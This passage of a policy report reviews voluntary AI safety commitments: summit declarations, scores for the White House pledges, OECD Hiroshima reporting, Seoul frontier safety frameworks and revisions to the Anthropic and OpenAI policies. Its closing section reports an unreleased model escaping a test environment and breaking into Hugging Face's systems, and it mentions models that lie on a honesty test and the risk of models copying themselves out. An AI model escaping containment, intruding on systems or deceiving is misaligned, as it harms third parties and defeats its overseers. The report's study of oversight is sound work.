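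The disagreement is largely about whether anyone will build on the text. If the signatories produce a common framework in 2027, companies will have agreed in advance to the principle of using it, and the vague wording will have been a reasonable concession. Otherwise, companies will have gained some good publicity and lost nothing, much like the banks whose environmental ratings rose after they made net-zero commitments.

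### Two more texts within a month

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His call includes a deadline and outside supervision, the two most obvious omissions from the Paris text. No government has promised to meet the deadline, so the call is not a commitment. Guterres had supported the idea of an AI agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2023, according to CeSIA, but had not persuaded governments to create one.

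The next text began with King Charles, who in September invited AI executives to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland, to consider whether they could agree on a set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organization that runs discussions on international affairs, developed the text in confidential talks. On 4 December it published ten principles, and the King held a reception at Buckingham Palace for the people who had worked on them.

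The drafters wrote that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans must stay in control (Associated Press, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). They also acknowledged "potential existential risks". Other principles cover fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, fulfilling work, and access to education (Constantin, *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). The principles are values to consult when making difficult choices, and *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) states that they were not meant to prescribe a system of regulation.

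It is not entirely clear that companies promised anything. Citing the BBC, LaCasse describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, but adds that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. The foundation says only that people from these companies contributed. If an executive helped draft a principle and the company later ignored it, the company could reasonably say it never made a commitment.

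Google was involved in these principles but had stayed out of the Paris Call. Companies can choose among several texts, and a text of broad values exposes them to less criticism than one with a duty to build shutdown mechanisms. Google may have stayed out for other reasons, such as not wanting to sign a declaration the US government had declined to sign. Either way, the growing number of texts lets a company look engaged without accepting the most specific promises.

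### Whether new texts renew the old ones

Each new declaration could renew earlier promises by reminding governments of them, or replace them by giving everyone something newer to discuss. Drafters usually present a new declaration as a continuation of earlier ones. For instance, when EU officials recommended the 2025 Paris statement to member governments, they introduced the summit as following from Bletchley and Seoul and classed the statement as a non-binding instrument (the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025)).

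The Paris Call lists five earlier efforts as its groundwork: the G7's Hiroshima process, the companies' safety pledge at Seoul, the Évian meeting, a Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026, and an appeal by leaders that same month. It omits all four summit declarations by states, including the one from the summit France hosted 21 months earlier. The signatories also did not record which of the earlier promises had been kept.

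Some promises recur, including the promise of common evaluation. At Bletchley, governments wanted better evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing. They agreed in Seoul to collaborate on testing guidelines. At Évian the G7 leaders wanted common standards, and in Paris the signatories committed to a common framework. The institute network did useful work on this in the meantime, so the repetition is partly a renewal of ongoing work. It also suggests that governments find it easier to repeat the promise than to fulfil it.

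The promise on risk thresholds fared worse. Ministers from 27 countries made it in May 2024, with a rough deadline of February 2025. The deadline passed, the next two summits did not take up the promise, and the Paris Call contains no common thresholds. No government withdrew from the promise, and no one revised the Seoul statement. This had much the same effect as diluting the promise, but critics have no revised document to compare with the original, and few people seem to have noticed.

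The wording of the UN's cyber norms has stayed the same, so critics can accuse a state that damages a power grid of breaking Norm F. But a government that has signed every AI summit declaration has made several overlapping promises in different words, so critics would first have to argue about which one applies.

The Swiss hosts of the 2027 summit could change this by publishing a list of what governments have promised since Bletchley and what came of those promises. This would take only a few officials, but the hosts would have to be willing to embarrass governments they had invited. Britain, meanwhile, wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 includes both the United States and China, and the Toronto researchers already grade its members' compliance.

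## Company pledges to the White House and the G7

Summit declarations mostly contain promises by governments, but AI companies have also made promises about their own models. Of two sets from 2023, only one later gained a reporting system. Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, but nobody arranged for them to report later on what they had done. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct also began without a reporting system, but in February 2025 the OECD opened a framework for companies to report on it every year.

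### The White House commitments after Biden

The Biden administration announced commitments from seven American companies on 21 July 2023, according to the Associated Press's *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They all said they would keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

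The July version applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that released a model slightly weaker than its rivals' best could argue that the pledge did not apply. The September version instead compared each new model with the company's own best model.

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody withdrew the companies' promises, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Officials in the Biden administration, which had sponsored the promises, had said they would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but their successors had little reason to do so. The commitments had never involved regular meetings or reports, so we can't use Gray's count of meetings and outputs to tell whether they had gone dormant.

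For a while the best evidence was Anthropic's deletion of the commitments from its website, which a watchdog group, The Midas Project, noticed in early March 2025, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech (2025) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that this was not "a change in substance" and that the company still followed the commitments. Anthropic was still updating a page about its voluntary commitments in July 2026. No other signatory seems to have publicly renounced the commitments either, but a company that had stopped keeping them would have had no reason to say so.

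On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration obtained its own pledge, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, did not sign the new pledge.

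The new pledge includes outside checks that the old one lacked. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company will set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump also said that a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. However, the auditors report to each company's own board rather than to the public, and the pledge is too recent to know whether the audits will happen.

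### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check whether companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. They then searched for evidence published by each company up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

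One indicator measures whether a company does internal red-teaming, in which its own staff attack a model to find its weaknesses. The commitment mentions misuse, societal risks and national security. Amazon had described how its staff red-team its AI systems by hand, so it got the point. Adobe had said that it red-teams Firefly, its image generator, but not made clear which risks it looks for, so it scored zero. That score means only that the public couldn't tell whether Adobe was testing for the risks in the commitment, and it may well have been.

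Each of the 30 indicators is worth 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI satisfied 25 and Apple satisfied four. The average score was about 53%, or 52% in the version that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025. Two companies have ranges below because the paper reports more than one score for each.

| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
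| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37–47%, Scale AI 37–40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

Scores varied even more between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated images and audio so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
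| Do research on risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Red-team models inside and outside the company | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report problems | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17–23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their weights, which gives the average of 17%. The higher figure comes from giving Palantir full marks instead of zero, probably because weight security is hard to grade at a company that mostly doesn't train its own models.

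A low score on security is especially hard to interpret because companies have good reasons not to publish the details. Anthropic, for example, missed a point because it had described tools for managing access to its systems but had not specifically said that it restricted access to the weights. Still, each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without helping thieves.

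The highest average is misleading too. Many companies got full marks for marking AI-generated images and audio because they didn't make models that produce any. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. Without those indicators it would have scored 77%, so its result hardly changes, but a company with few other points would look considerably worse. (Among the eight companies that did make such models, the average was 84%, still the best result for any commitment.)

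Companies did best on promises that required little of them or helped them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do, which companies selling a product would do anyway. All 16 got a point for belonging to a forum on AI safety, because they had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models.

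### Early signers and the Frontier Model Forum

The companies that signed first scored higher, and so did members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

These two correlations are effectively one finding, because the first seven signatories were the six forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored below the average for the September group, so early signing alone doesn't seem to have helped. But Inflection is only one company, and an unusual one, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

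The forum might have raised its members' scores. It publishes technical reports that are partly meant to help companies keep voluntary commitments, and it gives rivals a private place to discuss risks. However, some of the gap between members and other companies comes from the scoring method. Wang and colleagues scored two of the information-sharing indicators largely on forum membership. Without those two indicators, the gap narrows from about 34 percentage points to about 30.

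Much of the remaining difference probably reflects which companies join. The forum is for frontier companies, and the White House wrote its commitments mainly for them. These companies already tested their models for dangerous abilities and published long technical documents with each release. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing business practices likewise fitted the commitments better. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the extra two months are unlikely to explain the difference.

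Amazon and Meta could provide a better test because they joined the forum ten months after its founders. A researcher could score what each company had published by April 2024 and by the end of that year, then compare the change in score with that of companies that never joined. In the existing data, Amazon and Meta scored lower than the four founders. This could be because membership gradually improves companies' practices or because the most safety-minded companies founded the forum.

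### Why one score cannot show decay

Wang and colleagues scored companies only once, at the end of 2024, so their average of 53% doesn't show whether scores had risen or fallen since the companies signed. We also don't know how many points companies would have earned without making any commitments, because a red-teaming programme that began in 2022, before the pledges, counts just as much as one created to keep them.

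A company's disclosures and practices can also change at different times. A company might close a programme but leave the web page up. Or it might take down a page and continue the practice it described, as Anthropic said it had done.

Earlier checks don't solve the problem because they used different standards. In mid-2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, criticized OpenAI because its "bug bounty", which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded problems with its models, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for this commitment at the end of that year. OpenAI might have improved its programme by then, or Wang and colleagues might have been more lenient. Stein-Perlman thought the promise was so vague that even a bounty with large exclusions arguably complied with it.

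Nobody appears to have applied the 30 indicators again. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI and judged the voluntary commitments of frontier AI companies the most weakly designed. This is one analyst's judgement of their design, and it can't show whether companies were keeping them better or worse than in 2024. A repeated survey would be more useful. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is part of a series that scores major AI developers on how much they disclose, but it doesn't test the White House commitments.

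### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 began its work on AI at the Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and its ministers adopted the code of conduct that December. The code asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 actions, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly on their systems, and helping users recognize AI-generated content. Individual companies signed the White House commitments but not the code.

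In March 2024 the G7 decided to create a way to monitor how companies applied the code and gave the job to the OECD, according to the UK government (2024). After a trial that summer, the OECD launched the reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on topics from security and incident reporting to safety research. For example, a company had to explain how it tests its systems for risks and who is responsible for managing those risks. Responses had no page limit, and a company could describe a particular model, its policies as a whole, or both.

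The OECD publishes companies' answers in full and states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them first. Companies that take part can get recognition under the framework's brand, but this does not certify that they comply with the code. The OECD encourages them to update their reports once a year, but a company that stops reporting faces no penalty.

### Who came back

The OECD published the first 19 reports in the spring of 2025, and the total reached 25 by the end of the year. Its public list makes it possible to follow each organization into the second round:

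| | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25 | 35 |
| From organizations that had reported before | – | 16 |
| From new organizations | 25 | 19 |
| Earlier reporters that had not returned | – | 9 |

Sixty-four percent of the first group reported again, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of the nine others may only be late, since Amazon, the Japanese company ABEJA and the Danish company Milestone did not file their first reports until October or November 2025. TELUS Digital did not report again, but its parent company did. The clearest dropouts are SoftBank, Preferred Networks, AI21, KYP.ai and a small American research and education business.

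The growth in the total is a poor measure of participation by frontier AI companies. Ten of the 19 newcomers were French, including the company that runs the Paris metro, while none of the first 25 organizations to report was. A South Korean preparatory school has reported in both years. Meta and xAI have never reported. The OECD redesigned the framework in 2026 partly to attract smaller organizations, so this breadth is deliberate, but the number of reports is now even less informative about the companies whose models pose the greatest risks.

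France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of the new version in May, which probably explains why so many French organizations joined. Japan, which had started the process, supplied nine of the first 25 reports. The United States takes over the presidency in 2027, and if it shows less interest, fewer new organizations may join.

The framework has already survived one year of neglect by political leaders. Shamir and Khullar (2025) report in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that AI governance was mostly absent from the June 2025 summit. Yet OECD staff kept collecting and analysing reports, and five more arrived between October and December. Institutionalization is supposed to keep commitments going in this way when leaders lose interest, though five reports are weak evidence that it has.

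Promising to report has been a less reliable sign than reporting. In February 2025, 13 companies said they would take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. All 13 reported that year, and ten did so again in 2026. For the second version, the OECD (2026) announced a much longer list of organizations that had pledged to report. Six months later, 21 of the 56 had done so:

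| Organizations that pledged in May 2026 | Pledged | Reported by 30 November | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had reported in 2025 | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| Had never reported | 40 | 10 | 25% |

Mistral AI, the leading French developer, was among the newcomers that had not reported, while 14 of the 35 reports came from organizations that weren't on the list. Many of the listed organizations that had not reported could still do so, because the OECD accepts reports at any time and has moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027. But the pattern so far resembles the Johannesburg partnerships, many of which never began the work they had announced.

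The White House signatories that volunteered to report to the OECD in 2025 already disclosed more, on average, than those that didn't. Six of the 16 reported: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. They averaged 72% in Wang and colleagues' scoring, compared with 42% for the other ten. The scoring covered evidence up to the end of 2024, before the OECD framework opened, so reporting can't have caused the difference. Any later finding that reporting companies behave better will have to allow for this earlier gap.

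### What the reports are worth

For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues read the first 24 reports under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, one focused on particular models, and ten did some of each, which made the reports hard to compare.

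Most answers were also too general to check. Companies often didn't distinguish what they were already doing from what they planned to do, and they said they tested their models but didn't give results such as error rates. This was partly because many of the questions asked whether a company did something but not how. A company could truthfully answer that it had a privacy policy and reveal almost nothing about it.

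Bogen and colleagues found that some of the companies under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than others, even though they had the resources to write detailed answers. These companies instead pointed readers to documents on their own websites. Those documents may be informative, but if a company revises or deletes them, nobody can use the report to establish what the company was doing at the time. This is a serious flaw in a system that might otherwise have detected dilution.

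Writing a report may still change how a company works. The OECD published interviews with 11 of the first organizations to report, many of which said that coordinating departments and clarifying responsibilities had been as valuable as the finished report. This supports the managerial theory, although people who have spent weeks on a report have a reason to call it worthwhile. Bogen and colleagues note that some of the companies also objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports.

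The incentive to take part is weak even for organizations that know the framework well. Fewer than half of the 17 organizations on the task force that helped design it submitted a report in the first round.

The second version fixes some of these problems. Several questions now combine checkboxes with space for an explanation, according to OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, so the answers can be counted. According to OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organizations that reported between June and September 2026 build or use AI agents, and 20 of those 26 said they had specific ways of identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system in which an agent operates, including the tools and data it can reach. Such gaps were hard to see in the older, essay-like reports, but the new answers are no easier to verify.

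*Unmitigated?* (2026) points out that the new version also has no questions about which risks a company faces or which safeguards address each risk. A company could describe a thorough process for managing risk without naming any risks. If it later dropped its safeguards against theft of its model weights, for example, its next report might look much the same.

Changing the questions also made the 2025 and 2026 reports harder to compare. A practice that a company mentions only in 2026 may be new, or the company may have ticked a box for something it already did but hadn't thought to write about in 2025. The third round could allow the first good comparison over time if the OECD keeps the questions the same and companies put their answers in the reports themselves.

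## The Seoul commitments and companies' safety frameworks

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to hold back any model they could not make safe. Neither the White House commitments nor the Hiroshima code had required this. Each company also promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, and some of the new versions are less demanding than the ones they replaced.

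### What the companies promised

The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later.

The AGORA database of AI policies includes the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless reduced, and to explain how it had chosen those thresholds. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. If safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies' frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

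Under the Seoul commitments, companies choose their own thresholds, much as governments choose their own climate targets in a pledge-and-review system. But the two host governments assigned nobody to review the thresholds by comparing them or questioning the companies about them.

The signatories also wrote that their "approaches" to the commitments "may evolve in the future", so long as they tell the public and give their reasons. These approaches are set out in the pledge's eight numbered paragraphs, and the fourth contains the promise not to develop or deploy an unsafe model. Read literally, the clause allows a company to drop this central promise without breaking the pledge, provided it publishes an explanation.

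### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps track of the frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve in December 2025. Together with the list of missing companies in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, this accounts for all 20 signatories:

| Status in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
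| Something narrower published | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

METR had already listed the same twelve companies in March 2025, about a month after the deadline, but xAI's framework was only a draft. At most eleven companies therefore met the deadline with a finished framework. xAI published a fuller version that August.

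The deadline seems to have prompted companies that were inclined to publish to do so. METR's first review, in August 2024, covered only three frameworks, so most of the others probably appeared in the months before the Paris summit. The number then stopped growing, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, still counted twelve in March 2026. Mistral, a French company that had missed the deadline tied to the Paris summit, still had no framework when evidence collection for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ended that June, and neither did Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Most governments that missed the Paris Agreement's deadline for climate targets did eventually file them, but they had a secretariat to chase them and a yearly summit at which a missing target was embarrassing, whereas nobody set the companies a second deadline.

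A company can also publish a framework without carrying it out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Anthropic and xAI as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks, but the evidence is companies' survey responses. It lists OpenAI's implementation as in progress and Google DeepMind's and Meta's as unclear.

### What the frameworks contain

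Many of the published frameworks omit part of what the companies promised. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. At the end of 2025, only six of the 20 signatories (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had a published framework that covered both halves of the promise not to "develop or deploy". Three of the twelve frameworks, those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, had no capability thresholds.

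*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling, Murray and their colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that later signed the Paris Call of 2026.

They also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

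| Area | Median company | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could therefore triple its score without inventing anything. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

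The low scores on setting limits are the most relevant to the Seoul pledge. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because most relied on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. It is hard for outsiders to show that a company exceeded a limit it never defined.

Some of the shortfall reflects how the frameworks were scored. Nuclear and aviation companies had decades of accidents to learn from, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field. They also scored documents rather than behaviour, so a careful company with a thin document would score poorly.

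### Disputed breaches

One of the first disputes concerned Google's flagship model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made available in March 2025. Google published no safety report on it for weeks, and the first version, in April, had little detail, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Google replied that the March release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Critics considered this a breach because the public could already use the model. But the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model, so Google could also argue that it had been slow without breaking the commitment.

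Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes three later cases from the records of The Midas Project:

| Release | Company's own rule | Objection | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Do not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | It scored 71.9%, a week after xAI published the rule | The rule did not apply to a model designed for coding |
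| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Models with "High" cyber capability need safeguards against misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) | The safeguards may have fallen short of the required standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule was meant only for models that can also act autonomously for long periods |
| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Evaluate again after a material increase in performance | Its score on a reasoning test was 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google published no new evaluation | The older model's evaluation still applied, and additional tests had found the update safe |

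Each dispute is about whether a rule covered a particular model. In each case, the company that wrote the rule also interpreted it, and no independent body could settle the question before the release. OpenAI's defence was especially awkward because the company read the rule as depending on long-range autonomy, which it said it had no robust way to measure.

xAI's case is the clearest because its threshold was a number. A rival with a vaguer rule could have released the same model without anyone being able to point to a breach. This is the problem that came up with dated G20 promises, where precision exposes failures that vagueness would hide. Gallagher's cases also come from a group that looks for violations, so they show that breaches are plausible but not how common they are.

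In October 2024, Anthropic reported some lapses in its first year under its safety policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Its new policy extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the old one had led to rushed testing. That reason is plausible, and the three-day delay probably harmed nobody. But the longer interval made it easier for Anthropic to comply in future without changing its behaviour.

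### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of "if-then" commitments, which required Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of capability. The policy grouped these commitments into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for instance, covered models that could help people with modest expertise make biological weapons.

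The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows what happened next. Version 3.4 was still the latest version in November 2026, according to METR.

| Version | What became looser | What became tighter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; the ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | A new threshold for models that speed up AI research; internal reports on capabilities and safeguards |
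| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the tests for the next safety level in advance | A new threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general commitment to pause; the most demanding security standards become advice to the whole industry | Public risk reports every three to six months; a public list of safety goals |
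| 3.1, April 2026 | – | A statement that Anthropic may still pause when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2, April 2026 | – | A trust that helps oversee the company can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Public reports must disclose each redaction |

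(Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, and it is hard to class as looser or tighter.)

Outsiders noticed some changes that the changelog does not highlight. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that version 1.0 covered "containment", including the risk that a model might copy itself out of the company's systems, while version 2.0 covered only security against theft.

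Anthropic loosened several of its rules shortly before the old ones would have become demanding. In March 2025 it dropped the requirement to define the next level's tests, and on 14 May it exempted insiders. It first activated ASL-3 safeguards later that month. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one and removed the requirement.

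This timing could mean that Anthropic relaxed its rules whenever they were about to become burdensome. It could also reflect what Anthropic learned while preparing to apply them, which is when a company learns most about a rule. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as its assessment, although its policy did not require one, which suggests that it was not simply trying to avoid the work.

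### The end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public promise "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed this language, and the company's board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes a report in *TIME*.

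Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay depends on its rivals. Suppose Anthropic is about to build a model that could automate AI research and cannot yet make a strong argument that it is safe. If there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, Anthropic promises to delay for as long as it keeps a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, it promises to delay until its own are at least as good. If a competitor is racing ahead with poor safeguards, it has made no promise to delay. The commitment does not apply when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

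The main reason for the change was a collective action problem. Anthropic (2026) argues that if one developer paused and the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. It gave three further reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, since models passed quick tests of biological knowledge but longer studies did not settle how dangerous they were. The US government had become less interested in safety rules. Some of the strongest safeguards also looked impossible for one company to implement alone, because security experts consider protection against the most capable states "currently not possible".

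Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, said the old policy had put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked dangerous abilities. He did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure. If he is right about the incentive, a strict promise can make a company's risk assessments less honest when the company itself judges whether it has kept the promise. Besides rewriting the policy, Anthropic could have addressed this by using an outside assessor.

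Critics mostly accept that Anthropic would have been unwise to pause alone, but they object that it had promised to. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects examples of employees describing the pause as a firm commitment. In one, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka recalls being told more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it was later tempted to break it. He thinks the policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should answer for having won people's trust with it. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how favourable the political climate would be by 2026, and that the new commitments "still have some heft".

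Anthropic's old promise was weaker than either side suggested. In 2023 a footnote allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". From 2024 it could lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, as long as it acknowledged the overall danger and pressed the US government to act. Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not keep up, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

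They were at first hostile to the new version but came to prefer it because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise nobody will keep. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. Their main worry is that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's might copy the weaker pause without the new reports. One expert who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute thought the retreat had already "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

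Downs and his colleagues would have predicted most of this. A pause is a deep commitment because it demands far more of a company than a test or a report, and nobody could punish a rival for refusing to make it. Anthropic's framework had the highest score in the SaferAI study, and it put a designated officer in charge and required the board to approve changes. These arrangements did not prevent the change, but they helped ensure that Anthropic made it openly and published an explanation.

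### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had made its requirements depend on what competitors do. The second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's new policy because a rival must act first, but OpenAI decides whether each condition has been met.

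OpenAI then made its rules stricter after an accident. In the summer of 2026, one of its unreleased models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Around the same time, OpenAI concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which its framework requires safeguards even during development.

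On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. It paused training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its most capable models. The monitoring software samples everything a model writes, is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds roughly 20% to the computing cost.

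On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first to do so. Four weeks later, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run of this kind, and said that a framework was coming. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release, as set out in its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

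OpenAI slowed down when a model approached one of its thresholds, which is the best evidence so far that a framework can restrain a company. But the pause was short, and the break-in, which happened at about the same time, might have led to a pause even without a framework. There is also some doubt about who will apply the new rules, because the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

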